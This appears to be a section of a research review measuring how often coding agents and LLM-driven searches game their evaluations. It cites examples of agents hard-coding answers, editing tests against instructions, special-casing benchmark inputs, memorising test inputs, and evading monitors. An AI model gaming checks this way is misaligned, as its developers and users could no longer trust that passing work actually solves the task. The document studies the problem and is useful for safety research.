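*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested three commercial coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench. Each agent worked in a folder that contained the test cases and the testing script, and could edit both. On the 145 problems with fair tests, the agents hard-coded answers or tampered with the tests between 0.7% and 2.1% of the time. They did so 22% to 44% of the time on the other nine problems, which had flawed tests, such as ones that accepted only one of several correct outputs.

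Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, changed tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. If a function should return 2, for example, the altered test might pass only if it returns 3. The models were told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any pass meant that a model had broken those rules. With one altered test per task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the impossible tasks based on SWE-bench but only 2.9% of those based on LiveCodeBench.

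*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports reward hacking rates for agents that use tools, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants shortcuts in machine learning tasks, such as near-copies of test examples in the training data, and uses language models to judge the submitted solutions.

| Source | Setting | Gaming rate |
|---|---|---|
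| Gabor and colleagues | 145 problems with fair tests, three agents | 0.7–2.1% |
| Gabor and colleagues | 9 problems with flawed tests, three agents | 22–44% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, impossible LiveCodeBench tasks | 2.9% |
| Zhong and colleagues | GPT-5, impossible SWE-bench tasks | 76% |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Tool-use tasks, range across models | 0–13.9% |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine learning tasks with planted shortcuts | 57.1% of judgments |

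The rates differ by a factor of 100, and the kind of task seems to explain much of the difference. In EvilGenie, gaming was rare when an honest solution could pass and much more common when it often could not. This fits the formula $h/(g+h)$, but there are exceptions. GPT-5 rarely gamed the impossible contest problems. In BAITBENCH, the highest gaming rate for any task was 82.5%, but the rate was only 16.3% for the task with nothing to learn. Agents often read the hidden answers on that task, though the judges counted this as gaming only if it affected the submitted solution.

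Some violations are also less serious than others. Gabor and colleagues point out that many of the violations in ImpossibleBench were corrections to a wrong test, which a programmer might welcome. The models still had explicit instructions not to make them.

A single attempt per problem can't show how $h$ varies between problems. OpenAI's Codex, for example, hard-coded answers on one of the 145 fair problems, which gives its 0.7% rate. It may have a 0.7% chance of gaming each problem, in which case 1,000 attempts at any of them would almost certainly include gaming. Or it may game that one problem nearly every time and the others never. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by giving an agent the same problem several hundred times.

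Better instructions can greatly reduce gaming. On one set of impossible contest problems in ImpossibleBench, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 92% to 1%. In BAITBENCH, a prompt about valid methods cut the rate by only about six percentage points. The ImpossibleBench prompt may have worked better because it gave the model the alternative of stopping to explain what was wrong with the tests. When Zhong and colleagues let models end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's rate on one set of SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%. The option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

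An ordinary evolutionary search would lose this benefit, because a candidate that reports a faulty test gets no points, so the search discards it and builds on candidates that pass. To keep the benefit, the search would have to pause and alert a person when candidates report a problem.

It is unclear whether more capable models game more. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time, though the rate fell among Anthropic's reasoning models. Zhong and colleagues generally saw more gaming from more capable models on SWE-bench, but newer Claude models gamed less than an older one. Even a clear trend in $h$ would not show whether search reaches gaming or a genuine improvement first, because a better model also finds more genuine improvements, and the order stays the same if the chances of both double.

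### Gaming during searches

Gallego also counted outcomes, but in an experiment with selection. Three language models rewrote GPU kernels for 22 tasks, such as simulating fluids and computing cryptographic functions. Each search kept one kernel and replaced it only if a new version scored higher on a few measured configurations, such as particular input sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the final kernel on a configuration that the search had not used.

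In 53 cases the search improved the measured score by at least 5%. The improvement carried over to the new configuration in 37 of them but not in the other 16. Gallego attributes nine of the failures to kernels that were tuned for the measured configurations and ran slowly on others, and two to kernels that gave wrong answers on other configurations. Three used a strategy that suited only the measured data. In the last two, the original kernel was already close to the hardware's limit on the new configuration, so there was little left to gain.

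In one of the nine, the model added a special path for what it called "the benchmark case". The kernel ran about eight times as fast as the original on the measured configurations and 10% slower on the new one. The instructions required code that worked for any configuration and prohibited hard-coding particular values. The winning kernel complied with the wording because it read the value at run time and branched on it.

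Four of the 37 successes are also doubtful because their kernels contained a special path for the final configuration, which some task descriptions had accidentally revealed. The special paths disappeared when Gallego removed that information and reran the searches. Excluding these four leaves 33 of 53 winners, or 62%, with neither problem.

Gallego calls the special paths gaming. Under the distinction used for AlphaEvolve, most are closer to overfitting, because the kernels performed the task on the configurations the evaluator measured. The study is also small, with one type of chip and one search per combination of task and model. Gallego presents it as evidence that the behavior exists, not as a precise estimate of its frequency. Every search selected by score, so the results can't separate the effect of selection from a model's habit of writing special cases.

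In three searches that Gallego traced round by round, speeds on the measured and unmeasured configurations moved together until a specialized kernel became the parent. After that, the measured score kept rising while the kernel became slow or wrong on the unmeasured configurations. Gallego picked these three searches as illustrations, so they may show the pattern more clearly than most. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a similar order outside evolutionary search, with agents doing legitimate work before they exploited anything. It found gaming in 314 of 456 recorded runs, but those runs were gathered to study exploits, so the proportion does not show how common gaming is in ordinary use.

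*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating selection. Coding agents built 30 programs, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, and a hidden set tested the same features in combination. For example, a program might handle three database commands separately but fail a query that uses all three. Zhao and colleagues measured gaming as the gap between a program's pass rates on the visible and hidden tests.

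They compared three ways of searching. A linear search revises the latest version, whatever its score. A best-so-far search revises the version with the highest visible score, and a tree search builds on high-scoring versions along several branches. If selection by score were the main cause of the gap, the gap should have been smallest in the linear search.

No such pattern appeared. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points for all three search methods. With Codex, the best-so-far search had the largest gap, and the tree search passed the most hidden tests. With a third agent, OpenCode, the tree search had the largest gap. More search didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. But the agents could see the visible tests under every method, so they were working toward the score even in the linear search.

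The gap is an imperfect measure of gaming, because a program that handles features separately but not together may just be unfinished. Zhao and colleagues treat any gap as gaming because the instructions require the combinations to work. In one clear case of gaming, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. The largest gaps grew with program length, by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, as would be expected if genuine solutions become rarer faster than shortcuts do as programs get longer. Models with higher scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps.

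*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* compares evolution with reinforcement learning. The task was to devise strategies under simulated laws and regulations, and the study counted how many known loopholes each method found without being told to look for any. One method updated a model's weights by reinforcement learning. Another kept the weights fixed and evolved a population, using a language model to combine and alter its members. A third sampled many answers from the fixed model. All three had the same number of attempts.

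| Known loopholes found | Historical rules | Rules with planted loopholes | Fictional versions of the planted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 52% | 52% |
| Evolution | 53% | 52% | 59% |
| Plain sampling | 54% | 44% | 61% |

Neither reinforcement learning nor evolution was consistently better at finding loopholes. On the historical rules, reinforcement learning found more loopholes, and more of its strategies matched a known one (91% against 79%). A language model judged the matches and agreed with human reviewers on 93 of 100 checked cases. The historical set had only 32 items and the other two had 20 each, so differences of a few points may be chance. Evolution was not clearly more prone to gaming in either this comparison or the evolution strategies experiment, where only reinforcement learning produced a gaming model.

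Plain sampling did about as well as evolution on two of the three sets, which suggests that the results there came mostly from the model's own proposals. Something similar seems to hold for genuine solutions. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reanalyzed logged runs on mathematics and systems tasks and found that independent sampling can often match evolutionary search with a fraction of the tokens. On tasks like these, replacing evolution with sampling would save money but might not prevent much gaming, because someone still has to pick the answer with the best score.

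Vansh Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues on theoretical grounds that there is no fixed ranking among training, selection and prompt editing. A method that moves far from the original model may move in directions where the evaluator is accurate, while a small change can reach a nearby exploit. The paper gives an example from a production system, where one prompt change made the system imitate a judge model's preferred vocabulary. The share of explanations that satisfied the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at identifying defects.

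### Anecdotes without a denominator

Dharna and colleagues argue in *AI Finds A Way* that language models can "supercharge" the older ways learning systems go wrong. Their evidence is 26 anecdotes from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are firsthand accounts that scientists gave for the collection, and the rest come from publications and interviews. The editors mostly left out tests staged to provoke bad behavior, so most of the cases arose while researchers were trying to do something else.

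That makes the collection good evidence of gaming in real projects and of the forms it takes. It also supports a plausible mechanism. Some FunSearch programs called library functions based on what the functions' names suggested they did, and random edits to code can't use a name's meaning.

Anecdotes can't show whether language models have made gaming more frequent without a count of the searches in which nothing odd happened. Suppose 1% of searches end in gaming, whether they use random mutation or language models. A thousand searches by random mutation would produce about 10 cases, and 100,000 searches with language models would produce about 1,000, even though the rate is the same.

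People also remember failures better than routine successes. If a researcher retells half of the gamed runs but only one in a hundred of the ordinary ones, a true gaming rate of 1% looks like 34% to anyone who counts the stories. This objection applies more to people who treat the number of anecdotes as a measure of risk than to the collection itself, which presents its cases as examples and includes successes, such as the AlphaGo move that shocked Go players before it proved brilliant.

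Undetected gaming biases the record in the opposite direction. Zhong and colleagues' language-model monitors caught 86–89% of the violations on contest problems but only 42–65% on SWE-bench tasks. If a monitor catches half of all cases, 20 detected cases imply about 40 real ones. Hidden tests also miss some cases. In three EvilGenie cases, Claude Code wrote programs that passed both the visible and hidden tests with a shortcut that does not solve the problem in general. One of Gallego's kernels ran at a third of its original speed on the new configuration, although its code contained no suspicious branch.

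The sizes of these biases are unknown, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. A direct test would run the same task with the same evaluator and the same number of candidates, once with random mutation and once with a language model. Each version would be run with parents chosen by score and again with parents chosen at random. Someone would then read a random sample of all the candidates, not only the winners and the ones that look suspicious. If 1% of candidates were gamed, a reader would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.
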